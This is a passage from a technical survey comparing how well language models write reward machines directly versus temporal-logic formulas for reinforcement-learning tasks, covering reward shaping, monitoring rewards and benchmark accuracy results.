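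- **Take the reward back.** A reward of −1 on the transition from u2 to u3 cancels the payment only in the undiscounted total. If the agent breaks a decoration ten steps after the delivery, the penalty counts for 0.35 and the agent keeps the other 0.65.
- **Use a formula that settles.** Pannacci and colleagues accept only co-safe formulas, such as B. Their agent receives 1 as soon as success is certain and −1 as soon as failure is certain, and the episode ends in both cases.
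- **Separate the two requirements.** B can carry the reward for the delivery, while a second pair, (−1 : F(d ∧ last)), charges 1 for every step on a decoration, before or after the delivery.

The last option is probably closest to what most people would want from an office robot. It also sets an explicit penalty for breaking a decoration, which a single formula can't do.

De Giacomo and colleagues offer a more systematic remedy called monitoring rewards. A formula is temporarily true if the trace so far satisfies it but some continuation would not, and temporarily false in the reverse case. It is permanently true or permanently false if no continuation can change the verdict. The designer chooses one reward for each of these four conditions. The conditions need no extra states, because they depend only on the automaton's current state and the states it can still reach.

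Under A, u0 and u1 are temporarily false, u2 is temporarily true and u3 is permanently false. No state is permanently true, so if the designer reserved the large reward for permanent success, the agent could never earn it. A program can detect this before training starts. Under B, u2 is permanently true.

One of their examples, Cliff Walking, has the same form as the task of avoiding decorations on the way to the office. In this standard exercise, an agent must cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and the formula is ¬cliff U goal. The reward is −1 at each step while the formula is temporarily false, 1 when it is permanently true and −100 when it is permanently false. Once the formula is permanently true or false, the same reward would repeat at every later step, so the episode has to end there.

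### Shaping the reward

With a reward only at the delivery, the agent may wander for a long time before it gets any feedback. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, point out that goals written as logical formulas tend to give such rare rewards. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. Careless shaping can change which behaviour is best, but potential-based shaping can't, by a theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

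γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's discount factor. When we add up these extras over an episode, discounting each by its time, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. The agent's actions don't affect this number, so they can't improve on the best policy by collecting extras.

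The proof requires the extra reward to use the agent's own γ. All terminal states must have the same potential, and if a time limit cuts an episode short, the potential at its last step must be 0. The potential must also be a function of the state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a potential over automaton states meets this last requirement once the automaton state is part of the agent's state.

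Camacho and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine. They treat it as a small environment in which the agent can choose any label at each step, and compute v(u), the best discounted reward available from each state u. With a discount factor of 0.9, a machine that gives a reward of 1 at the delivery and then ends has v(u1) = 1 and v(u0) = 0.9. They then set Φ = −v. The table compares this with the more obvious choice, Φ = v.

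| Event | No shaping | Φ = −v | Φ = v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Pick up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Step on a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Step on a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Deliver | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the minus sign, the agent earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this unfortunate but unavoidable, because failure and success must have the same potential. Breaking decorations is still not the best policy. An agent that waits forever without coffee collects 0.09 at each step, for a discounted total of 0.9, and an agent that delivers gets the same 0.9 plus the discounted reward for the task. With the plus sign, the agent loses 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. In the experiments in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*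 (2023), the plus sign also worked and gave shaping rewards that were easier to interpret.

Shaping has helped in some experiments but not in others. Camacho and colleagues found clear gains in two grid worlds but none in a continuous world with moving balls, the only one of the three where they used a neural network. Toro Icarte and colleagues also found that shaping helped in discrete environments but not in continuous ones. Parac and Ardon, who train neural networks on images of a grid, found that shaping sped up learning.

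### Why formula A gives no credit for the coffee

Parac and Ardon calculate v slightly differently. They also discount the reward on the transition itself, so v(u) is the largest value of 0.9 × (r + v(u′)) over the transitions out of u, with terminal states at 0. They recommend a smaller discount factor here than for the agent, because one transition of the machine takes the agent many steps. Assume that the delivery ends the episode and that the agent's own discount factor is 0.99. The two formulas then give:

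| | Formula B | Formula A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(u1) | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| v(u0) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Extra for waiting without coffee | −0.008 | −0.009 |
| Extra for picking up coffee | 0.081 | −0.009 |

Under A, picking up the coffee earns the same reward as standing still because the entry for {c, o} in the compiled table leads from u0 straight to u2. The calculation lets the agent choose any label, so an agent without coffee counts as being as close to the reward as an agent with coffee. This shortcut never occurs in OfficeWorld because no square has both a coffee machine and an office.

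The shaping is still potential-based, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets no help with the first half of the task. Potentials that count the transitions to the accepting state, which Camacho and colleagues used in earlier work, have the same weakness, because u0 and u1 are both one transition away from that state under A. The potential of Parac and colleagues, which is higher for states closer to the accepting one, would have it for the same reason.

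Camacho and colleagues' example formula allows the shortcut, but the machine they draw does not. The formula includes F(c ∧ F o), which a single step with both coffee and office satisfies. The drawn machine sends every label with c and no d from u0 to u1, including those with o. The potentials in the drawing, −0.9 and −1, fit that machine. Compiling the formula as written gives both states a potential of −1.

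One easy repair is to have the calculation skip labels that never occur, which requires a list of those that can. Parac and Ardon have their language model write a similar list of the momentary events that can happen together at one step. Another easy repair is to use the variant of A that requires a later office visit, F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d. On the direct route, the JSON machine for this task has no shortcut, so it gets the same potentials as B.

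### Rewards that a language model chooses

When the model writes the machine directly, it can put any reward on any transition, and these rewards need not come from a potential. Suppose c means "the agent is carrying coffee", the machine returns from u1 to u0 when the agent puts the cup down, and the model adds a bonus of 0.1 for each pickup. The agent can then put the cup down and pick it up again every two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever after the first pickup is worth about 4.9, while the delivery is worth at most 1. The printed Meta-World machine of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, described earlier, has a loop like this.

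A bonus can also change the best policy without a loop. Suppose the agent can deliver coffee in 15 steps using a machine 3 steps away, or in 14 steps using a machine 5 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 only for the delivery, the 14-step route is better, with a discounted return of 0.229 against 0.206. A bonus of 0.2 at the pickup raises the return of the 15-step route to 0.352 and that of the 14-step route to 0.347, so the agent now prefers the longer route.

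The logic route can still have these problems, because a person or a model chooses the pairs. The pair (0.1 : F(c ∧ last)) gives a reward of 0.1 at every step whose label contains c, which creates the same loop. But a formula with one reward at the end leaves fewer numbers to get wrong.

A safer method is to ask the model for one number per state, a potential that measures how far along the task the agent is, and have a program calculate the transition rewards from these potentials. If u1 has a potential of 0.1 and the other states have 0, a pickup gives a reward of 0.099 at a discount factor of 0.99. Putting the cup down one step later gives −0.1, which is −0.099 after discounting, so the loop's total reward is zero. The two coffee routes also keep their original order. The model can still choose unhelpful potentials, such as a higher number for u0 than for u1, which would slow learning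 without changing the best policy.

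## Reported accuracy of each route

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives one language model the same instructions on both routes and compares the resulting reward machines. Researchers have measured each route separately, with different tasks, models and definitions of a correct answer. When writing the automaton directly, recent models produced the right machine in nearly every run on short tasks for simulated agents. When models write temporal logic formulas, the share of correct formulas ranges from 2 to almost 100 per cent, and the test set seems to matter more than the model.

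A few studies come close to comparing the two routes. Parac and Ardon tried three set-ups with one model, but all three asked for an automaton. Rabiei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same robot instructions in two ways, but both ended in a formula. Li and colleagues had models write reward machines for four grid tasks and also prepared LTL formulas that roughly match those tasks. No model had to write the formulas, which were input for a competing agent trained to follow them.

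### Results on the direct route

Parac and Ardon ran the most careful test of the direct route. They used Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, on twelve tasks, four in each of three simulated environments. The first environment is the grid of coloured shapes. In the second, a robot arm works with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. In the third, the agent picks up coloured boxes and balls in a 3D room. The tasks include fixed sequences, an endless loop, ordering rules such as "red before blue", and bans. Each task is described in a single English sentence, such as "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order."

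The model attempted each task ten times in each of three set-ups. In the first, it received the experts' propositions and wrote one machine for the whole task. In the second, it received the same propositions but wrote separate machines for independent sub-goals. In the third, it invented the propositions itself, then wrote separate machines as in the second. The table shows how many runs produced a machine equivalent to the expert's.

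| Environment | Given propositions, one machine | Given propositions, split prompt | Own propositions, split prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured grid | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Robot arm | 10 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Room in 3D | 37 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| All | 87 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 114 of 120 |

The prompt accounts for the difference between 87 and 120, since the model, the tasks and the propositions were the same. With the single-machine prompt, the model failed every time on three of the four robot tasks, whose goals the robot can complete in more than one order. It never failed on the fourth, which only requires putting the cube into the drawer.

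All six failures with the model's own propositions were malformed machines, for example non-deterministic ones. Two occurred on opening the drawer and window, three on picking up six objects in order of colour, and one on the ball, box, ball task. In every run, the model's propositions could express all the reference propositions that the tasks needed.

A program that loads the machine can detect malformed output and ask the model again. If each new attempt failed as often as the first, one retry would reduce the failure rate from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A system with a strict loader would therefore probably do better than 114 of 120.

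The figures are optimistic in other ways. The 120 runs come from only twelve sentences, so they mostly show that the model is consistent. If we treat the twelve as a random sample of similar tasks, success on all of them is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The equivalence test is also weak on bans, as explained earlier, and bans appear in two of the twelve tasks, or 20 of the 120 runs in each set-up. For the endless loop, the test compares only sequences that complete one cycle.

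Li and colleagues had already tried the four grid tasks in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Each model wrote five machines for each task. Its prompt contained the output format, a description of the grid, the propositions and the reward function in English. The researchers checked by hand whether each machine gave exactly the rewards in the description. This check is stricter than Parac and Ardon's because it also covers intermediate rewards and penalties, but it depends on careful reading.

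o3 produced a correct reward machine in all 20 runs, each with the same structure as the researchers' own. GPT-4o was correct in 15 of 20 runs. It succeeded every time on three of the tasks and failed all five times on the fourth, which was to visit six objects in order of colour. The researchers' machine for that task has ten states and 18 transitions, and each of GPT-4o's attempts differed from a correct machine by a single transition.

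GPT-4o got roughly 94 per cent of the transitions right on this task but scored zero, because only fully correct machines count. Scoring whole machines is right for reinforcement learning, since one wrong transition can reward the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't show how close the model came. The errors also look systematic, because with random slips at a rate of one in 18 we would expect some attempts to have no errors and others to have two or three.

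Gemma-4-31B wrote an equivalent machine for the same task in all ten runs of every set-up. This doesn't prove it is better than GPT-4o at writing automata, because its prompt also included physical constraints and the two groups of researchers checked the results differently. But Gemma-4-31B is a newer model, so at least some of the difference probably comes from general progress in language models.

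The largest test of the direct route, by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, used the least informative measure, a language model's judgement of the output on 1,000 grid tasks. Models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote the machines without human correction, and the larger models scored clearly higher. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing correct labelling code, so a single overall score would mix two abilities.

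A judge is an understandable choice for these tasks because they have no single correct machine, and trace equivalence would need one agreed machine per task. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns them into a red circle, and then move the circle to a green goal. The environment already detects success, so the machine only divides the task into rewarded steps, and there are many reasonable ways to do this.

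In the same paper, a person had to step in for three of the six groups of tasks for which GPT-4o wrote the machines. The sample is small, but this is the only figure here for how often a machine was good enough to train an agent in practice. The success rate of one half is much lower than the equivalence rates, partly because people were also correcting poorly chosen rewards, whereas Parac and Ardon's prompt sets the rewards in advance.

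The success rates of trained agents don't show how accurate the generated machines are, because Parac and Ardon trained their agents on the expert-written machines. In the task of closing the drawer and the window and then locking both, the model wrote an equivalent machine in every run with the split prompt, but the agents succeeded in only 53 per cent of episodes. They reached 97 per cent with perfect labels, and 92 per cent with the original labels and a different learning algorithm. The low figure came from errors in the labels and a learning algorithm that handled them poorly.

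### Results on the logic route

Far more people have tested translation into temporal logic, mostly for software requirements and robot commands. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated general-purpose models on 306 sentences chosen to be tricky and 141 from textbooks. The prompt gave the model the propositions and the phrases they stand for. NuSMV, an automatic checker for temporal logic formulas, then tested whether the model's formula was equivalent to the reference formula.

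If the two formulas weren't equivalent, NuSMV also tested whether one implied the other. The direction of implication matters for rewards, though a plain equivalence score counts a one-way implication in either direction as a failure. Suppose the reference for the coffee task is formula A, F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d, and the model writes F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d, which requires the office visit to come at a later step than the coffee. Every trace that satisfies the model's formula also satisfies A, so an agent can't earn the reward for anything A forbids, though it may miss some rewards that A would give. If the model instead omitted G ¬d, the implication would run the other way, and the agent could earn the reward while breaking decorations.

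Danso and colleagues compared three prompts. One briefly described the task, the next added the full grammar, the meaning of each operator and examples, and the last asked the model to complete Python code that builds the formula. They found that:

- models were better at the syntax of LTL than at its meaning;
- more detailed prompts generally helped;
- the Python version improved overall performance substantially.

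The last result agrees with Rabiei and colleagues' experiment on robot tasks, where writing code also beat writing the formula directly.

The same study tested whether models understand the formulas they write by asking them to decide whether a given trace satisfies a given formula, which amounts to running a short program. Even models with a Python interpreter made mistakes. Almost all the general-purpose models did worse when translating into the backward-looking logic, which has operators such as "since" and "yesterday", than into ordinary LTL. Camacho and colleagues' backward-looking reward formula for the coffee task may be easier for a person to follow, but these results are a reason not to ask a model to write such formulas.

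Bayat and colleagues built their benchmark from 897 different generated formulas, leaving out any that no trace satisfies and any that every trace satisfies. They then added 578 rewritings in which "not" appears only directly in front of a proposition, for a total of 1,475. The measure here was also equivalence to the reference formula, and Claude Opus 4.7's scores of about 68 and 48 per cent, given earlier, use it.

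The lowest scores come from *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which tests translation of sentences that depend on their context. The table shows the percentage of formulas that are well-formed and the percentage that are equivalent to the reference.

| System | Well-formed | Equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 67.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 78.2 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | 63.8 | 7.1 |
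| Gemini 1.5 Pro, five examples | 74.6 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8 | 15.4 |
| Lang2LTL | 41.2 | 2.1 |
| NL2TL | 58.7 | 6.8 |
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7 | 27.8 |

The NeuroNL2LTL system restricts the model's output with a grammar and repairs formulas that don't parse, so at least 87.6 per cent of even the most complex formulas are well-formed. These steps do much less to ensure that the formulas have the right meaning. The system got 72.2 per cent of the sentences wrong, and only 6.3 points of that were malformed formulas, so a parser would catch about one error in eleven. Also testing for formulas that every trace or no trace satisfies would raise the total to 13.8 points, or about one error in five. On the direct route with the model's own propositions, by contrast, a program could detect every failure that Parac and Ardon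 found.

Results on real software requirements fall somewhere in between. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 112 requirements from two aerospace systems without examples and got 49 right, or 44 per cent. In one error, it wrote a formula of the form G(valid_mode → output = …), which requires the system to set its output at the moment it enters the mode, although the requirement allowed time for this. The same mistake in a reward formula would penalize an agent for not being at the office on the step when it picks up the coffee.

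*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* is more favourable, concluding that current models, given a few examples and no special training, are already accurate enough to be useful in practice on requirements written in free prose. That judgement applies to formulas that an engineer will review. Formulas used to reward a learning agent need to be more accurate, because the agent does not check them.

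*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds the same gap between form and meaning across many studies. According to the survey, models write well-formed LTL more than 90 per cent of the time, but no study reports an error rate in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. The first claim looks too general, given that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all stayed below 80 per cent in the table above. The second fits the other results, in which the scores close to 100 per cent come from narrow collections, such as CW and Rabiei and colleagues' 15 hardest robot tasks.

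### A comparison of other notations

One study, NILE (February 2026), held the model and the descriptions fixed and changed the notation. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, translated 2,040 descriptions written by students. It was right 92.21 per cent of the time when translating into a notation designed to follow English and 80.00 per cent when translating into regular expressions and grammars, so the notation close to English led to about 60 per cent fewer errors.

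The NILE study tested neither automata nor temporal logic as output, so it doesn't show which route is better, but it suggests that the choice of notation can matter as much as the choice of model. If the better notation is the one closer to English, the answer would depend on the task. "Visit the library, the kitchen and the mail room in any order" is close to three F operators joined by "and", while a staged instruction such as "first do this, and if that happens go back to the start" reads more like a list of states and transitions.

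### The results side by side

The table lists the main results. If a logic-route study reports more than one result, the table gives the strongest general-purpose one.

| Route | Study and date | Task | Model | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Parac and Ardon, 2026 | 12 tasks for simulated agents, 10 runs each | Gemma-4-31B | Same shortest finishing sequences as the expert's machine, up to 15 steps | 120 of 120 with given propositions, 114 of 120 with its own |
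| Direct | Li and colleagues, 2025 | 4 of the same tasks, 5 runs each | o3 and GPT-4o | Researchers' reading of each machine | 20 of 20 for o3, 15 of 20 for GPT-4o |
| Direct | Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025 | 1,000 grid tasks | Open models of several sizes | Score from another language model | Larger models scored higher |
| Logic | Danso and colleagues, April 2026 | 447 sentences with given propositions | General-purpose models | Equivalence to a reference formula | Better at syntax than meaning, and much better overall when writing Python |
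| Logic | Bayat and colleagues, June 2026 | Benchmark of 1,475 formulas, and robot instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | Equivalence to a reference formula | About 68 per cent, and 48 per cent on the robot instructions |
| Logic | *NeuroNL2LTL*, May 2026 | Sentences that depend on context | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | Equivalence to a reference formula | 15.4 per cent |
| Logic | *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, December 2025 | 112 aerospace requirements | GPT-4o, no examples | Correct meaning | 49 of 112, or 44 per cent |
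| Neither | NILE, February 2026 | 2,040 student descriptions | gpt-oss-120b | Share of correct translations | 92.21 per cent in a notation close to English, 80.00 per cent in regular expressions and grammars |

The direct route has the higher numbers, but the rows differ in too many ways to show that it is more accurate. The difficulty of the test set is probably the most important difference. On the logic route, GPT-4o, which several of these studies tested, scored 8.3 per cent on sentences that depend on context when given no examples, but 100 per cent on Rabiei and colleagues' hardest robot tasks, where it wrote formulas through Python. It scored 44 per cent on aerospace requirements, also without examples, and wrote correct automata in 75 per cent of runs on the four grid tasks.

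The accuracy of NL2TL, a system built to translate, also varies widely, from the 98.2 per cent on CW reported earlier to 6.8 per cent in the NeuroNL2LTL test. The mix of tasks can decide the result even within the direct route. With the single-machine prompt, Gemma-4-31B got 100 per cent on the coloured grid and 25 per cent on the robot arm. Testing only on the grid, as Li and colleagues did, would have made this simpler prompt look good enough.

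Tests of the two routes also use different kinds of sentences. The reward machine tests use short instructions that researchers wrote for an agent, usually with about five propositions. The logic tests include requirements that engineers wrote for other purposes and formulas that a program generated to cover a range of complexity. Nobody knows how well Gemma-4-31B would write automata for the aerospace requirements, or how often it would write the right formula for the ball, box, ball task. I would guess that it would get that formula right most of the time.

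The models also differ in age. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, although tests that include them appeared as late as May 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Schön and colleagues tried on robot instructions, are much stronger. There seems to be no published accuracy figure for either on the direct route.

Equivalence also means different things in different rows. The logic studies mostly compare formulas over infinite traces, while a reward machine for an episodic task reads finite ones. On infinite traces, X ¬a ("at the next step, not a") and ¬X a ("it is not the case that a holds at the next step") are equivalent. They differ at the last step of a finite trace, where there is no next step, so X ¬a is false and ¬X a is true. A formula that passes an equivalence test over infinite traces could therefore compile into a machine that gives reward at the wrong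 time. Conversely, G F a and F G a differ on infinite traces, but on finite ones both mean that a holds at the last step, so a model that wrote one in place of the other would fail the test and still produce the right reward machine.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the same model, settings and number of attempts on both routes, and give both the same kind of help. If the model may reason in words before it writes the automaton, it should be able to do so before it writes the formula, since such reasoning accounted for much of the gain from Rabiei and colleagues' code method. If a program reports non-deterministic guards and lets the model try again, a parser should do the same for formulas. If the model may split a task into several small machines, it should also be allowed to write several formulas for a program to join.

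The prompts for both routes should contain the same sentence and the same propositions, defined the same way, so that the results can be compared without translating between vocabularies. A second round, scored separately, could let the model invent the propositions, because users will often want that. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* criticises four common benchmarks for recording only the final formula, which hides whether an error came from finding the propositions or from getting the timing wrong. A comparison of the two routes would also need to separate these errors.

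The test should compare the reward machines, because they determine the rewards the agent receives. On the logic route, that means compiling the formula and attaching rewards by a rule fixed in advance, such as a reward of 1 at the first step where the formula becomes true, after which the episode ends. The direct prompt would have to state the same rule. A program can then run the two machines together and look for a label on which their rewards differ. If each machine has four states and there are three propositions, the program has to check at most 16 pairs of states with 8 labels each, or 128 cases. This covers traces of every length, so the test needs no 15-step limit and can include traces that break a ban.

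The reference answer needs as much care as the accuracy measure. The coffee sentence has at least four reasonable formulas, and a test that accepted only one would partly measure whether the model guessed the formula the researchers prefer. Researchers could reword such sentences until only one reading remains, or list the reasonable readings and accept any machine that matches one of them. Saha and colleagues' results show that ambiguous ordering alone can lower a benchmark score by about 20 points.

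The choice of tasks could easily decide which route scores higher. Errands that can be done in any order favour the formula, tasks like the lift with three floors favour the automaton, and LTLf can't state tasks that count in groups. Researchers should report results for these three kinds of task separately, because an overall average would mostly reflect how many of each they included.

The test would also need many more tasks than existing tests. Researchers would need about 430 different tasks per route to distinguish 95 per cent accuracy from 90 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving both routes the same tasks would usually reduce this number, because both would then face the same hard sentences. More runs on the same twelve sentences would not help much.

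A smaller first test could use Parac and Ardon's twelve tasks, which already have expert-written machines and lists of propositions. Somebody could give Gemma-4-31B the same sentences, ask for LTLf formulas instead of machines, compile the formulas, and compare the results with the expert-written machines. This test could not detect a five-point difference, but it would show whether the logic route also has trouble with the robot tasks whose goals can come in any order. The single-machine prompt failed in all 30 runs on those tasks.

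## What lowers accuracy, and how each route fails

The best scores in the previous section come from short, familiar tasks with a ready-made list of propositions. Accuracy falls, sometimes by more than half, when the task is unusual, needs a large machine, or requires the model to match the words of a sentence to a long list of propositions. Many of the extra errors are hard to notice because the output still loads.

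### Unfamiliar problems

*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast can work out an automaton or only recall one they have seen. Each problem describes a set of strings, typically over the letters a and b, in English or as a regular expression. The model has to write a DFA in JSON that accepts exactly those strings.

Ninety problems came from textbooks and university exercises with solutions online, and 180 were new. The researchers wrote 60 of the new ones by hand, combining several constraints or hiding the task in a story, such as a sequence of chess moves. They generated the other 120 from random automata with five to eight states, in which one letter can lead from a state to several next states. They turned each automaton into a regular expression, often deeply nested, using Arden's theorem, an algebraic rule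 for eliminating states one by one. The model then had to find a DFA for that expression.

| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published, direct question | 84.2 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| New, direct question | 20.67 | 29.33 | 59.12 |
| New, step-by-step reasoning | 16.67 | 23.33 | 51.90 |
| New, step-by-step reasoning with one worked example | 19.33 | 28.10 | 55.87 |
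| New, four standard construction methods | 24.10 | 54.00 | often timed out |

The figures are percentages of correct automata. All three models also answered all 50 factual questions about automata correctly, so they had learned the definitions.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered every score on the new problems by four to seven points. A short explanation before the code had helped a lot in Rabiei and colleagues' robot tasks, but it only had to put a few errands in order. On the new problems, the model carries out a long construction by hand, and an early mistake affects every later step. Prompting the models to try four textbook construction methods helped Gemini a great deal and GPT-5.1 slightly.

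Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the published problems mostly reflects memorisation, but size may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. In their leading example, all three models built a correct automaton for strings whose third-to-last letter is a, but failed when the fourth-to-last letter had to be a and "bb" could not appear before any a. The smallest DFA has 8 states for the first language and 17 for the second, so the second problem is larger as well as less familiar. Of the 120 generated problems, 51 are in the hardest class, which the researchers describe as needing at least 13 states.

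In LTLf, the same two languages can be written as F(a ∧ X X last) and F(a ∧ X X X last) ∧ ¬F(b ∧ X(b ∧ F a)), where "last" again holds only at the final step. The new constraint adds one clause to the formula, and the compiler works out the 17 states. The benchmark therefore mostly tests the ability to work out states, which the logic route leaves to a program. When a problem starts from a regular expression, a standard program could convert it to an automaton without error.

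The wrong automata had some recurring faults. For the expression a\*(a+b)(a+b)\*a, where + means "or", one model took the language to be "ends in a", missing that the string needs at least two letters. Another model correctly described a language as "ends in ab" but built an automaton for "ends in ba". Models also tended to test their automata only on strings that should be accepted, so the automata accepted too many strings. In a reward machine, this mistake would reward the agent for failing the task.

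When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers gave it up to three hints. The first listed strings that its automaton misclassified, the second identified the stage where the error occurred, and the third gave the exact error, such as a missing transition. Every model corrected all its failures on easy problems, mostly after the first hint. On the hardest problems, between 39 and 54 per cent of the failures remained after the third. Feedback from a program can therefore correct small errors, but it may not be enough to fix a large automaton.

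The scores could be slightly too high because the checks could miss a wrong DFA. A program compared each DFA with the reference on every string of up to six letters and on 2,000 random strings of 7 to 15 letters, and two people then inspected each DFA. Two 17-state automata can agree on every string of up to 15 letters and still differ on a longer one.

These string puzzles are a poor guide to simple errands such as the coffee task, which needs few states. Newer models have also replaced all three that were tested. But for an unusual combination of rules, the direct route is probably less reliable than Parac and Ardon's results suggest.

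### Larger machines and more complicated formulas

In *LLM-FSM*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) measured how size affects accuracy for a different kind of automaton, the controllers inside computer hardware. They generated 1,000 automata with 4 to 59 states and had GPT-5 invent a realistic purpose for each and describe its behaviour in English without naming the states. In the set-up closest to the direct route, a model turns the English into a list of states and conditional transitions in YAML, a text format similar to JSON. A program converts the list into hardware code, and a test that covers every transition compares the code's output with the reference at each clock cycle.

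| States | Average transitions | Average words of English | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of 18 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 14 | 12 | 409 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 87.4 | 65.2 |
| 14 to 27 | 32 | 780 | 83.2 | 76.6 | 68.2 | 38.5 |
| 27 to 59 | 65 | 1,265 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 23.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores are about what we would expect if each transition had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. That error rate would give scores of 94, 85 and 72 per cent for the three groups. At the same rate, the automaton for visiting six places in any order, which has 192 transitions, would be correct about 38 per cent of the time.

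This extrapolation is rough. The English in LLM-FSM describes the transitions group by group, so the model is close to transcribing them. For "visit six places in any order", it would have to derive 64 states from one sentence, although their regular pattern might help. The LLM-FSM scores may also overstate accuracy, because Wu and colleagues discarded any automaton that a language model could not reconstruct correctly from the English description. Only 62 per cent of the largest automata passed that check, compared with 96 per cent of the smallest.

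The better output format depended on the model. GPT-5-mini was right 65.0 per cent of the time when it wrote the hardware code directly and 41.5 per cent when it wrote YAML. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 59.0 per cent of the time with hardware code and 70.4 per cent with YAML. Some of the YAML failures were formatting errors, which a program catches. In others, transitions were missing, extra or out of order, or the machine left a state one step too early or too late. Leaving a state at the wrong step resembles confusing F o with X F o in a formula.

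On the logic route, the language model never writes the automaton, but the automaton's size still predicts errors. Bayat and colleagues fitted a statistical model to results from five language models to separate the effects of formula length, the nesting of temporal operators, the length of the English and the size of the compiled automaton. Automaton size had the strongest association with failure. With the other measures held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in automaton size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half, which would lower a 70 per cent success rate to about 51 per cent. Formula length and nesting also mattered for every language model, while the length of the English clearly mattered for only one.

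A large automaton probably indicates that the conditions in a formula interact in complicated ways, which also makes the sentence hard to translate. This may not apply to a plain list such as F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F p₆, which has a large automaton but a repetitive formula. Bayat and colleagues generated their formulas at random, so few of them would be lists like this.

### New settings and new wordings

A correct pattern is useless if it contains the wrong propositions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* introduced VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores the pattern and the propositions separately. Its sentences cover a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. Matching a phrase to a named condition is called grounding. In the warehouse, for example, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock), and "look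 for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become search(wine_glass).

The fine-tuned T5 model from NL2TL translated every sentence correctly in all three settings when the sentences already had correct placeholders. Grounding was much harder. The table shows the best result in each setting across three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) and two prompts.

| Setting | Single propositions matched correctly | Sentences with every proposition correct |
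| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and rescue | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Traffic lights | 69.5 | 51.4 |
| Warehouse | 34.4 | 13.0 |

The warehouse has 80 kinds of object, and even a prompt that listed everything in it didn't raise the score above 13 per cent. With the best available component at each step, the paper reports 54.4 per cent on the whole job for search and rescue, 60.1 for traffic lights and 46.2 for the warehouse. The last two figures are higher than the share of sentences with every proposition correct. They almost match the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on two example traces, one good and one bad, which the paper measures separately, so they probably count some wrong formulas as correct.

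The three models that did the grounding are small and old, so a current model would surely do better. The perfect translation scores should also be read with some caution, because the benchmark has only 43 sentence patterns. Bayat and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, a far stronger general model, on the benchmark's requirements, and it got 69 per cent right without examples and 76 per cent with them. NL2TL's T5 was probably more familiar with the patterns and conventions than Claude.

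The search and rescue tasks include a deliberate ambiguity: "avoid" can be an action with its own proposition, as in avoid(gas_leak), or an instruction that a condition must never hold. A model that confused the two in an office task could write G ¬avoid_decoration, which is well-formed but requires the agent never to avoid a decoration.

The direct route has the same problem, since an automaton's guards also use propositions. Most of the good results on that route come from tests with a few propositions. A long list from an existing robot system would be harder on either route. Schön and colleagues claim that their classifier handles unseen propositions and temporal patterns, but it still has to find the right places in the instruction.

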